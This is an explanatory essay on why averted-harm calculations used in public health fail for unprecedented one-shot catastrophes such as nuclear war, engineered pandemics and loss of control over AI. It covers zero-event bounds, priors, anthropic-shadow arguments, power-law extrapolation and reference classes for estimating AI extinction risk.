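# Evaluating prevention without base rates: why averted-harm measures fail for one-shot catastrophes

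## How prevention fields calculate the harm they avert

Public health agencies and other bodies that try to prevent recurring harm commonly judge a measure by its averted burden, which is the harm that would have occurred without the measure minus the harm that did occur. Estimates of the deaths that vaccination or tobacco control has averted are familiar examples. An agency can count the harm that did occur, but it has to estimate the harm that would have occurred. It usually starts from the rate of harm before the measure existed, or where people still don't have it.

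Some harms have no base rate. Nuclear-armed powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, and humanity has never lost control of advanced AI, yet governments, foundations and researchers fund or do work to prevent both. An event is unprecedented if nobody has yet observed it, which leaves no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. A one-shot catastrophe is an event that can happen only once, or after which no one can correct course and try again. Severe reactor accidents, large pandemics and mass-casualty terrorism fall between unprecedented events and common harms, with a few past cases each. How far anyone can evaluate work to prevent such events depends on which inputs to the ordinary calculation are missing.

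### The formula and the sources of its inputs

For a measure that grew out of research, the calculation is a product of five factors:

averted burden credited to the research = population × base rate × proportional reduction × loss per event × attribution share

The base rate is the observed frequency of an event per unit of time or per person. Population times base rate gives the number of events expected in a year without the measure. The proportional reduction is the fraction of those events that the measure prevents, and the loss per event converts events into years of life. The attribution share is the part of the averted burden credited to one cause, such as a research programme. Without this share, the product is the burden averted by the measure as a whole.

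A census supplies the population, and surveillance supplies the base rate. Kostova, Reed and colleagues (2013), in *Influenza Illness and Hospitalizations Averted by Influenza Vaccination in the United States*, began with hospital admissions from a network that covers 60 counties and about 22 million people. The network records only patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. To account for the rest, they multiplied by 2.7, a ratio from the 2009 pandemic with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 4.5, and assumed that it also held in ordinary seasons. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also models the burden of flu because, it says, its surveillance does not capture every illness, hospital stay or death. Even a closely watched disease therefore has a partly estimated base rate, though the estimate starts from actual patients.

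Calculating the proportional reduction requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the measure or the research. Evaluators estimate it from a comparison group of people, places or periods without the measure. They create this group in a randomised trial or find an existing one in an observational study. For a vaccine, the reduction depends on the share of people who take it and its effect on them. Kostova and colleagues took coverage from a national household survey and averaged effectiveness estimates from published studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Where they had no separate effectiveness figure for people over 65, they assumed 70% of the effectiveness in younger people, then tried 40% and 80% to see how much the assumption mattered. They counted only the direct protection of vaccinated people, leaving out infections prevented because fewer people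 passed the virus on.

Deaths and illnesses differ in how much they cost their victims, and health agencies put them on one scale with the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The unit comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which, as Bhutta (2025) recounts in *Global Burden of Disease 2023*, began in 1991. The study's latest round, by Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, computes DALYs as the sum of two quantities:

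- years of life lost: the number of deaths multiplied by the standard life expectancy at the age of death;
- years lived with disability: the number of people living with a condition multiplied by its disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

Someone who dies with 30 years of standard life expectancy left adds 30 DALYs, while someone who lives for ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 adds two. Hay and colleagues estimated the world total for 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs, about 65% of it from early death. They used more than 120,000 data sources, including disease registries, surveys and clinical records.

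The same study also reports attributable burden, which readers easily confuse with averted burden. Attributable burden is the part of present harm that would disappear if a population's exposure to a risk, such as smoking or high blood pressure, fell to the level that minimises harm. Hay and colleagues calculate it by multiplying a disease's burden by the fraction due to the excess exposure. Averted burden, by contrast, is the harm that prevention has already removed. Both measures compare the actual world with a counterfactual one and depend on observed disease.

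The attribution share is the least settled of the five factors. In *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research*, Glover, Montague and colleagues (2018) estimated how much of the health gain from newer treatments for arthritis, osteoporosis and back pain to credit to British research. They checked the author addresses on 2,762 papers cited in 22 clinical guidelines and found that 30% had at least one author in the United Kingdom. Dividing each paper among its authors lowered the share to 25%, and counting only the corresponding author lowered it to 24%. The method had given 17% in two earlier studies, on cancer and on cardiovascular disease, and Glover and colleagues thought 30% high for a country that produces 7–9% of the world's biomedical research. Their estimate of the annual return on the research money falls from 6.8% to 4.5% if the share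 is 20%. Their share at least came from counting citations, whereas a series of Australian studies assumed that research had produced half of all improvement in healthy lifespan and acknowledged having no evidence for the figure.

Attribution also poses a conceptual problem that better bibliometrics would not solve. Suppose a vaccine saves lives only with both a laboratory discovery and a delivery programme. Removing either one would eliminate the whole benefit, so each has a counterfactual contribution of 100%, and the two add up to 200%. An attribution share avoids this double counting by dividing the credit, but no observation determines how much each should receive.

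### A worked example, and how data correct it

Take an invented country of ten million people where a disease kills 50 people per 100,000 each year. Without prevention the country should expect 5,000 deaths a year. A vaccine reaches 80% of the population and halves the risk of death among those who take it, so the proportional reduction is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the programme averts 2,000 deaths. If each of those people gains 30 years, that makes 60,000 life-years. A research programme with an attribution share of 10% gets credit for 6,000 of them:

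10,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.40 × 30 × 0.10 = 6,000 life-years a year

Once the vaccine is in use, the health agency records 3,000 deaths instead of 5,000. Multiplying 3,000 by 40% gives 1,200 averted deaths, which is too few because the 3,000 already reflects the vaccine's effect. *Impact of Influenza Vaccination on the Burden of Severe Influenza*, a study of older people in Spain, uses the correct formula, n × r / (1 − r), where n is the observed number of events and r is the proportional reduction. In this example, the formula gives 3,000 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 2,000 averted deaths.

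Comparing the forecast of 3,000 deaths with the actual number can also reveal mistakes. Feedback means later outcomes that show whether an estimate or a measure was right, soon enough to correct it. Suppose next year's death register shows 4,000 deaths. If the deaths are independent of one another, chance does not explain the gap, because a count with an expected value of 3,000 typically varies by about 55, the square root of 3,000. Either the vaccine programme prevents only 20% of deaths (5,000 × 0.8 = 4,000), or the disease has become more dangerous and would have killed about 6,670 people without the vaccine (6,670 × 0.6 ≈ 4,000). The programme averted 1,000 deaths in the first case and about 2,670 in the second.

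The agency can't tell from the register alone which is right, but it can with a comparison group. If a similar region without the vaccine still has 50 deaths per 100,000, the agency overestimated the vaccine's effect. If that region now has 67, the base rate has risen and the vaccine works as well as the agency thought. The agency can also check the figure of 30 years per death against the ages on death certificates, and the 80% figure with a coverage survey.

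The 10% attribution share is the only factor that cannot be checked against records, because no register shows how many people would have died had a research programme never existed. Glover and colleagues concede that without a control to show what would have happened otherwise, nobody can know whether their estimates are accurate. They also estimate that health gains follow research funding by 16 years, so evidence of a programme's effects tends to come long after the decision to fund it. The attribution share is therefore weakly supported even in medicine, where the evidence for every other factor is strongest, and a comparison between health research and catastrophe research should not treat it as a problem only for catastrophe research.

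The estimate of averted harm depends strongly on the base rate. In the 2006–07 flu season the virus was mild, and vaccination averted about 1.1 million illnesses, the fewest of the six seasons that Kostova and colleagues studied. The total was low because there was less flu to prevent, even though the programme had improved. The prevented fraction, which is averted cases as a share of the cases that would have occurred without vaccination, had risen to 13.5% from 10.6% the season before.

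Uncertainty in the base rate also carries over to the averted harm calculated from it. For 2010–11, Kostova and colleagues estimated 5.0 million averted illnesses, with a threefold interval from 2.9 to 8.6 million, while the interval for the prevented fraction ran only from 16.0% to 20.3%. The correction for unrecorded patients scales the number of illnesses but largely cancels out of the fraction. If a base rate is known only to within a factor of 100, the averted burden is known no more precisely, however well a trial has measured the reduction.

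### Five properties of an "unprecedented one-shot catastrophe"

The phrase "one-shot catastrophe" combines five separate properties: no past events, no repetition, no untreated group, a changing hazard and possibly no surviving evaluator. Each undermines the calculation of averted harm in a different way.

With no past events, there is no base rate. Dividing zero events by any number of years gives zero, which hardly anyone would accept as the true risk of nuclear war. Analysts can still count the population at risk and argue about how much a measure would reduce the risk, but they can't calculate how much harm a 40% reduction would avert without knowing the original risk.

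When an event can happen only once, evaluators get no feedback with which to correct their estimate of any factor, even if they have a plausible value for each. Suppose a measure lowers the yearly probability of an event that would kill all ten million inhabitants of the invented country from 1% to 0.6%. The expected gain is 0.004 × 10,000,000, or 40,000 deaths averted a year, twenty times as many as the vaccine averts. But there will never be a year with 40,000 fewer deaths. In nearly every year nobody dies of this cause, with or without the measure, and once the event happens there are no later years to observe. The vaccine's 2,000 averted deaths are also an expected value, but the actual count stays close to it.

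Evaluators cannot directly measure the proportional reduction without an untreated group. A treaty that binds every state, or a safeguard that protects the whole world, leaves nobody outside it to compare with. Health economists sometimes face a similar problem. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* obtains its counterfactual by simulating the pandemic without vaccines while holding restrictions, behaviour and new variants as they actually were. That is a strong assumption, since people without a vaccine would probably have behaved differently, but the simulation started from a model fitted to a recorded epidemic. Without a comparison group or such a model, evaluators have no measured total to which they can apply the attribution share.

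An old base rate is a poor guide to a changing hazard, but researchers can still estimate the harm averted if they have a trend to extend and something to check it against. Clark, Mahmud and colleagues (2023) did this in *Estimating the global impact of rotavirus vaccines on child mortality*. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children, and deaths from it among under-fives fell from about 346,000 in 2006 to about 143,000 in 2019. Most of that fall came from a general decline in deaths from diarrhoea, but a before-and-after comparison would have credited the whole fall to the vaccines. For each country that adopted a vaccine, Clark and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the death rates of the preceding five years and extended it as the counterfactual. For low- and middle-income countries with suitable hospital records, they compared the model's results with rotavirus admissions,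 using patients who tested negative for the virus to correct for other changes in admissions.

The last property is that a catastrophe might leave nobody to evaluate it. Nobody could then measure the loss per event, so analysts must take it from a model or set a ceiling, such as the death of the whole population. This also distorts the evidence for the base rate, because people can only examine histories in which someone survived.

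These properties do not always occur together, so a method that works for one hazard can lack the data it needs for another. The year-2000 bug, a fault in programs that stored years as two digits, had no precedent on its scale and no second occurrence, but some organisations and countries had repaired far less than others, and people could compare the results in January 2000. Nuclear war between powers has never happened either, and no group of nuclear rivals lives without deterrence, but survivors could study a limited exchange, and it might not be the last. Loss of control over AI, in its worst form, has all five properties: it has never happened, it could not happen twice, safety research that reached every developer would leave no untreated group, each generation of systems changes the hazard, and there might be nobody left to learn from the result.

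## What a record of zero catastrophes can show

A hazard that has never struck has no base rate to put into the formula, but a long record without a catastrophe is still evidence against very high risks. If there had been a 50% chance of a nuclear attack in every year since 1945, the world would almost certainly have seen another one. Statisticians can calculate the highest risk that is consistent with the record, but they have to add an assumption to get a single best estimate. They can learn almost nothing from the record about whether a preventive programme has worked.

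### The highest risk compatible with no events

Surgeons meet a milder form of the problem when a new operation has not yet killed anyone. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, began with the probability of such a run. If each operation carries the same risk p, and one operation does not affect the next, the chance of n operations without the complication is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

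(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n operations ends in catastrophe, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is close to 3/n, provided n is more than about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit was 4 in 1,000 for the larger series and 12 in 100 for the smallest.

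The same formula works with years in place of operations. Japan is still the only country to have suffered atomic bombings, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Hiroshima marks 81st anniversary of atomic bombing* (2026). The world has therefore gone 81 years without another wartime use of nuclear weapons, which puts the upper bound on the yearly risk at 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6%. Nuclear war between nuclear powers would involve such use, so the same bound applies to its risk. The record for advanced AI is far shorter, and five years without a catastrophe would exclude only yearly risks above 45%.

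A bound of 3.6% means that any higher risk would have produced so long a quiet run less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the true risk has a 95% chance of lying below 3.6%. To say how probable different risks are, an analyst needs a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible risks before the data come in. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a prior that treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable. After s events in n trials, his rule of succession gives the chance of an event in the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no events in 81 years, this is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

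Priors of the usual kind work like an imaginary record added to the real one, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Laplace's prior is equivalent to two imaginary years with one nuclear attack between them. The 1 in 1/83 is that imaginary attack, and the real record contributes only to the denominator. Other priors give other answers from the same 81 years:

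| Prior | Equivalent imaginary record | Estimated yearly risk | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (uniform) | 1 attack in 2 years | 1.20% | 3.6% |
| Jeffreys | half an attack in 1 year | 0.61% | 2.3% |
| One attack a century | 1 attack in 100 years | 0.55% | 1.7% |

Statisticians call both the Laplace and the Jeffreys priors "noninformative", meaning that the choice of either should have no material effect on the answer. With 50 events in 1,000 trials, the two estimates would differ by less than 1%, but with no events in 1,000 trials, the Laplace estimate would be about twice the Jeffreys estimate.

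Winkler and colleagues recommend building the prior from real information instead. In their example, an old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per 1,000, and a new agent has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%. A prior centred on the old agent's rate lowers that upper limit to 0.11%. This works because the old agent has a measured rate and resembles the new one. Nuclear war and AI catastrophe have no similar predecessor with a measured rate, so an informative prior for them has to come from some other kind of evidence.

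Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can produce misleading results. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive for a rare, dangerous disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound for the test's false-positive rate gave her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gave about 5%. Similarly, an evaluator of averted burden who cautiously takes 3.6% as the base rate for nuclear war credits every preventive programme with three times as much averted harm as one who takes 1.2%.

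These calculations assume that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. Neither assumption fits nuclear weapons well, since the number of armed states, their arsenals and their warning systems have all changed since 1945. If the risk varies, the record limits only its average over the period. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If the risk that year was 50%, the same 95% bound would still allow a risk of 2.8% in each of the other 80 years. Nor can the record of the previous 81 years rule out a new weapon or policy raising the risk to 20% next year.

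### Why the record cannot reveal a successful programme

Suppose a research programme halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. A year without the event has a probability of 99.5% if the programme worked and 99% if it did nothing. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, is 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. Each further quiet year multiplies it by the same amount. To reach a ratio of 20 in favour of the programme takes

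ln 20 / ln(0.995/0.99) ≈ 595 years

A catastrophe-free period as long as the one since 1945 would yield a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Someone who was initially 50% sure that the programme worked would become 60% sure.

Even if the programme works, the catastrophe will probably happen before enough evidence has accumulated, because the chance of 595 quiet years in a row is only 0.995^595, or about 5%. The catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the programme had failed. A working programme halves the probability of catastrophe in a given year, so the event would shift the odds against the programme only by a factor of two.

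Even a programme that removed a 1% yearly risk entirely would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to show its effect. As a rule of thumb, the number of years needed is three divided by the reduction in yearly risk, so halving a 0.1% risk would take about 6,000 years to show. Halving a 10% risk would take about 55 years to show, but few people would accept such a high risk for that long.

Even these figures assume that the evaluator knows the original risk, which in practice nobody does. A record of zero catastrophes is exactly as likely with a programme that halved a 1% risk as with a useless programme where the risk was always 0.5%. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1, however many years the record covers.

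Prevention is much easier to detect for a recurring disease. If a vaccine halves the 5,000 yearly deaths in the invented country, the agency will record about 2,500, and chance typically moves that count by only about 50. If the old death rate is known and would otherwise have stayed the same, the likelihood ratio would typically reach 20 after a day and a half, when the agency would have expected 20 deaths and recorded about 10. Reporting delays and seasonal swings would make detection slower in practice, but the drop would be plain within the first year. The vaccine and the research programme achieve the same proportional reduction, but the disease provides many more events to count.

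### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A record can also show no catastrophes because a catastrophe would have left nobody to record it. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) illustrates it with a toy model in which a huge volcanic eruption has a probability P of 0.5 of occurring in some past period, and humanity's forerunners have a probability Q of 0.1 of surviving it.

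Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and inhabitants survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with someone to study the past, and on 50 of these, about 9%, the survivors find an eruption. In general, this apparent probability is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). The true probability, 50%, is 5.5 times as high, and the ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect and concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on the historical record for events certain to cause extinction. They thought the effect applied to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares where scientists estimate their frequency from traces on Earth. They noted that the largest impact craters are all old, which they considered a possible sign of the effect.

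In the toy model, the true probability can exceed the apparent one by at most a factor of 1/Q. This correction is small for nuclear war. If such a war had a 90% chance of leaving survivors (Q = 0.9), the true risk would be at most 11% higher than the apparent one. The effect becomes large only for events that would leave hardly anyone alive, such as the worst form of losing control over AI.

One way around the bias is to use a fact that our survival does not guarantee. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the date at which the Earth formed. If some cosmic process sterilised planets often, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before the process had much time to act. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this date with a model of how many habitable planets formed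 at each time, and ruled out a rate above roughly one sterilisation per billion years at 99.9% confidence.

Their bound covers natural events, and they extend it to one kind of human-made risk. Some physicists had worried that particle accelerators might set off a process that destroys the planet. Cosmic rays cause comparable collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion a year. This extension depends on similar collisions having already occurred in nature. They state that their bound does not cover nuclear war or engineered organisms, which have no natural equivalent.

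Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used a simpler method in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, based on how long humans have survived. If the extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Surviving that long would be about a million times less likely at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year than at a rate near zero, and ten times less likely at 1 in 87,000. They conclude that the natural extinction rate is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second.

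Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked whether selection undermines the result, because a species might need a long time to develop the science to date its own fossils. In their simplest model, where this development is a single chance step, correcting for selection at most doubles the upper bound on the extinction rate, however long the step usually takes. If extinction were frequent, the few species that became scientific would mostly have done so unusually early and would look back on a short past, whereas humans look back on a long one. The argument fails only if science almost never arises early. If it always took exactly 200,000 years, every scientific species would have survived at least that long, whatever the extinction rate, and the record would carry no information about that rate. They find such a fixed timescale implausible, partly because modern human behaviour appeared in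 parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it spread through Europe and western Asia.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that no correction was necessary. Survivors know both that they survived and how many eruptions they find. Ćirković's factor of 5.5 comes from the eruption count alone, with survival taken for granted. But survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that this cancels the correction.

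We can see the cancellation by comparing an eruption probability of 1/2 per period with one of 1/11. In this example, the chance of surviving each eruption is still 10%, and survivors find one eruption in 11 periods.

- Among survivors, 39% would find exactly one eruption if the probability is 1/2, and 10% if it is 1/11. This favours the higher risk by a factor of 3.9.
- The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14% if the probability is 1/2, and 39% if it is 1/11. This favours the lower risk by a factor of about 280.

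Together they favour 1/11, the observed frequency, by a factor of about 72. Anyone who ignored survival and just counted eruptions would get the same factor. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches the same conclusion using the example of a planet whose sky is more likely to be blue if catastrophes are rare. If the planet's inhabitants correct their history for the sky being blue, they must also count the blue sky as evidence.

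Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence never depended on its volcanoes. The Martian would not need to correct for an anthropic shadow. An Earthling with the same geological data has the same evidence about eruptions, so Thomas sees no reason for the two to disagree.

Defenders of the shadow can reply with an analogy to habitable planets. Most planets may be unable to support life, yet every observer lives on one that can, so nobody should conclude from living on a habitable planet that such planets are common. Likewise, in a large enough universe some planets will survive whatever the rate of eruptions, and observers will find themselves on those. The disagreement is over whether a person's own existence counts as evidence. Under the self-indication assumption it does, and it favours hypotheses with more observers. Frequent fatal eruptions leave fewer observers,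 so the factor of 280 returns. Someone who takes their own existence as given, and asks only what kind of survivor they are, keeps the factor of 3.9 in the other direction. Thomas prefers to apply known chances in the ordinary way, leaving aside what a person ignorant of their own identity ought to believe, but concedes that this choice is controversial.

For natural hazards, the dispute over the anthropic shadow matters little in practice. The correction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider plausible changes their bound only slightly. Turchin (2022) accepts the shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon* but still expects the Earth to remain habitable for millions of years in most plausible cases. Thomas has the stronger argument about the toy model, at least for anyone who would reason like the Martian. But even if Thomas is entirely right, the question of human-made risks remains open. Snyder-Beattie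 and colleagues limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival did not test the risk from advanced AI, which did not exist during that time.

### Whether quiet years can settle a dispute between worldviews

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, makes the more radical argument that people who disagree about AI catastrophe may keep disagreeing however much evidence they collect, as long as no catastrophe occurs. The essay defines a probability as canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks agree on it, given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid strike is canonical even though nobody has witnessed one, because measurements of orbits provide direct evidence that makes rival estimates converge.

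For AI, the essay contrasts two ways of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a mocking parable in which the risk resembles an incoming asteroid. In the author's reconstruction, a theory that is simple to state in one framework's concepts is clumsy in the other's, and each framework gives more prior weight to its own simple theories. Then comes the main premise, the "Evidential Screening Property": a theory that predicts doom and a theory that predicts safety both fit the history so far, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. By Bayes' rule,

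posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and if the ratio is 1, everyone stays where they began.

Suppose the pessimistic theories imply an 80% chance of catastrophe and the optimistic ones 1%. Someone who gives the pessimistic theories 95% of the weight arrives at an overall probability of 76%, and someone who gives them 5% arrives at 5%. Averaging over many theories does not make their estimates agree, because they disagree about the weights. The paper sets a limit on the gap between the estimates and does not conclude that any number is as good as another. The limit depends on how hard it is to translate one framework's concepts into the other's.

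This part of the mathematics is sound, but it depends on the author's assumption that the likelihood ratio stays near 1, which is often false. If two theories give constant yearly risks of p and q, the likelihood ratio favouring q over p after n years without a catastrophe is ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^n. For nuclear weapons, 81 such years favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 5% by a factor of about 59, enough to overturn a fairly strong prior, but favour 0.1% over 1% only by a factor of about two. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence against extremely pessimistic estimates, but it does little to settle a tenfold disagreement about the base rate, and therefore about averted harm.

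The author also writes that a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the priors, but this is true only for some theories of the risk. If one theory puts the risk of catastrophe at a constant 1% a year and another at 0.1%, a thousand years without a catastrophe would favour the second by a factor of about 8,500. Many serious worries about AI instead assume that it is harmless until it passes some level of capability and dangerous afterwards. A theory of this kind gives the quiet years before that level a probability of nearly 1, as an optimistic theory does, so those years barely help to decide between them. Once systems reach that level, each further quiet year is evidence for the optimistic theory.

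The essay also discusses evidence that drives people's views further apart. If a new model finds many unknown software flaws, one camp may see capabilities outrunning control, while the other sees a warning that will prompt regulation. People do react this way, but the essay's own proof treats the likelihood ratio between two fully specified theories as the same in every framework. Any observation must therefore change everyone's odds between those two theories by the same factor. Camps can react in opposite ways only when they compare loose families of theories and weight the members of each family differently. More exact theories would leave less room for opposite reactions.

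The last difficulty the essay raises is defining the catastrophe. Some writers define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite record can confirm that a loss is permanent. The essay proves that any workable test for such an event must misclassify some possible futures. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing an event that people could recognise when it happened, such as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, but this leaves out catastrophes that unfold more slowly.

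The asteroid case is tractable because rival theories make different predictions about things astronomers can measure before any impact. The same could hold for AI if rival camps agreed in advance, as the author proposes, on which earlier signs would raise or lower their estimates of the risk. Without such signs, someone who expects danger only above a capability level that no system has reached has no reason to change their mind after another year without a catastrophe.

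## Inferring the risk from smaller events, similar events and near misses

No engineered pandemic has wiped out a country and no AI system has taken over the world, so analysts have no base rate for either. They instead estimate the risk from events that have happened, such as small biological attacks, inventions that looked dangerous and near-meltdowns at reactors. How good the estimate is depends on how closely these events are connected with the catastrophe and how far analysts must extrapolate from them.

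### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Small wars, attacks and epidemics far outnumber large ones. Researchers often describe the pattern with a power law. In its simplest form, for events that kill at least one person, the share of events that kill more than x people is

P(more than x deaths) = x^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If α is 0.5, each tenfold increase in size makes an event about three times rarer (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2), whether the step is from 10 deaths to 100 or from 10 million to 100 million. An analyst who has estimated α from small events can therefore calculate the frequency of events far larger than any on record.

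A small error in the exponent hardly matters near the data and matters enormously far away from them:

| Exponent α | More than 1,000 deaths | More than 1 million deaths | More than 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 7,600 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 71,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 660,000 |

Raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 divides the estimate by four at 1,000 deaths and by 87 at 5 billion. A record of 50 attacks should contain about three with more than 1,000 deaths if α is 0.4 and about one if it is 0.6, but either count could easily occur by chance under either exponent.

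Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, applied the method to biological attacks. They took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier work on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, which gives each attack a 1 in 71,000 chance of killing more than 5 billion people. They assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. For wars, the exponent is 0.41, and about 1 in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be the cause in a tenth of these extreme cases, and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 0.5 in a million.

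Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this extrapolation "naive" and warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, partly because they leave out future biotechnology. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite from 1972 to 2014, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, and they killed five people, a billionth of the number in the extrapolation. The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, so counting only the one fatal attack would lower the terrorism estimate roughly fortyfold.

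An evaluator of averted harm cannot ignore the largest events, even though there are no data on them. With α at 0.5, events ten times as large are about three times rarer, so they account for about three times as many expected deaths. Most of the expected harm therefore comes from the largest events.

It is also not always clear that a power law is the right curve. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths from major epidemics over about 2,500 years and concluded that the largest death tolls follow a power law. The implied exponent is below 1, which makes the mean number of deaths infinite. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed their 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits equally well. The power-law exponent was 0.344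 for epidemics above about 33,000 deaths and rose as Corral restricted the data to larger ones, as one would expect if the true distribution were log-normal.

The two curves look alike over the recorded range but imply very different losses. In a companion paper, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), Corral calculated the expected final toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The log-normal curve gives about 109 million deaths, which Corral thought exaggerated, while a power law with an exponent below 1 gives no finite answer. The world population limits the deaths, but the average then depends heavily on that limit.

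Extrapolation is less fragile when it covers a shorter distance. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and measured the intensity of each as deaths per thousand people in the world per year. They estimated the share of epidemics more intense than i as

0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001)/0.0113]^(−1/1.40)

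For large i this is a power law with an exponent of 0.71. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7, and under the formula about one epidemic in 285 is at least that intense. To turn this share into a yearly risk, Marani and colleagues in effect multiplied it by the number of epidemics that start each year, which varied ninefold over the record. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as 1918's now occurs about once in 400 years, compared with once in 91 years at the time. If new diseases emerged three times as often as today, the interval would fall to 127 years.

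An earlier conference abstract by Marani and colleagues extended the curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and put the average interval between such pandemics at less than 12,000 years. That pandemic would be roughly 90 times as intense as the one in 1918. When the curve is extended that far, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.6, compared with nine for biological attacks that kill 5 billion. The larger uncertainty is whether the same curve holds for pandemics more intense than that of 1918. A disease that kills nearly everyone it infects may need properties that no ordinary epidemic has, and we cannot test this with the record of past epidemics.

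Scientists can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones because the same process causes both. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and known physics relates an asteroid's size to the energy it releases, so they can estimate both how often large impacts occur and what size would cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers can also check the estimated frequency by counting large objects through telescopes. Good physics is not sufficient without enough recorded events. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of how often extreme solar storms recur. The researcher who made one of the estimates compared the two and could only place the probability "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

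### Choosing events that are similar enough

Superhuman AI has no smaller version with a record of deaths from which to extrapolate. Analysts can still look for a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to supply a probability for the new one. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several such classes and concluded that they support a probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff offers these figures as starting points, which people should then adjust in the light of other arguments. The classes differ widely, both from one another and internally:

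| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that it drives extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
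| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest mean is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Comparing AI's effect on humans with humans' effect on large animals gives a high estimate, while comparing predictions of AI catastrophe with earlier predictions of doom gives a low one.

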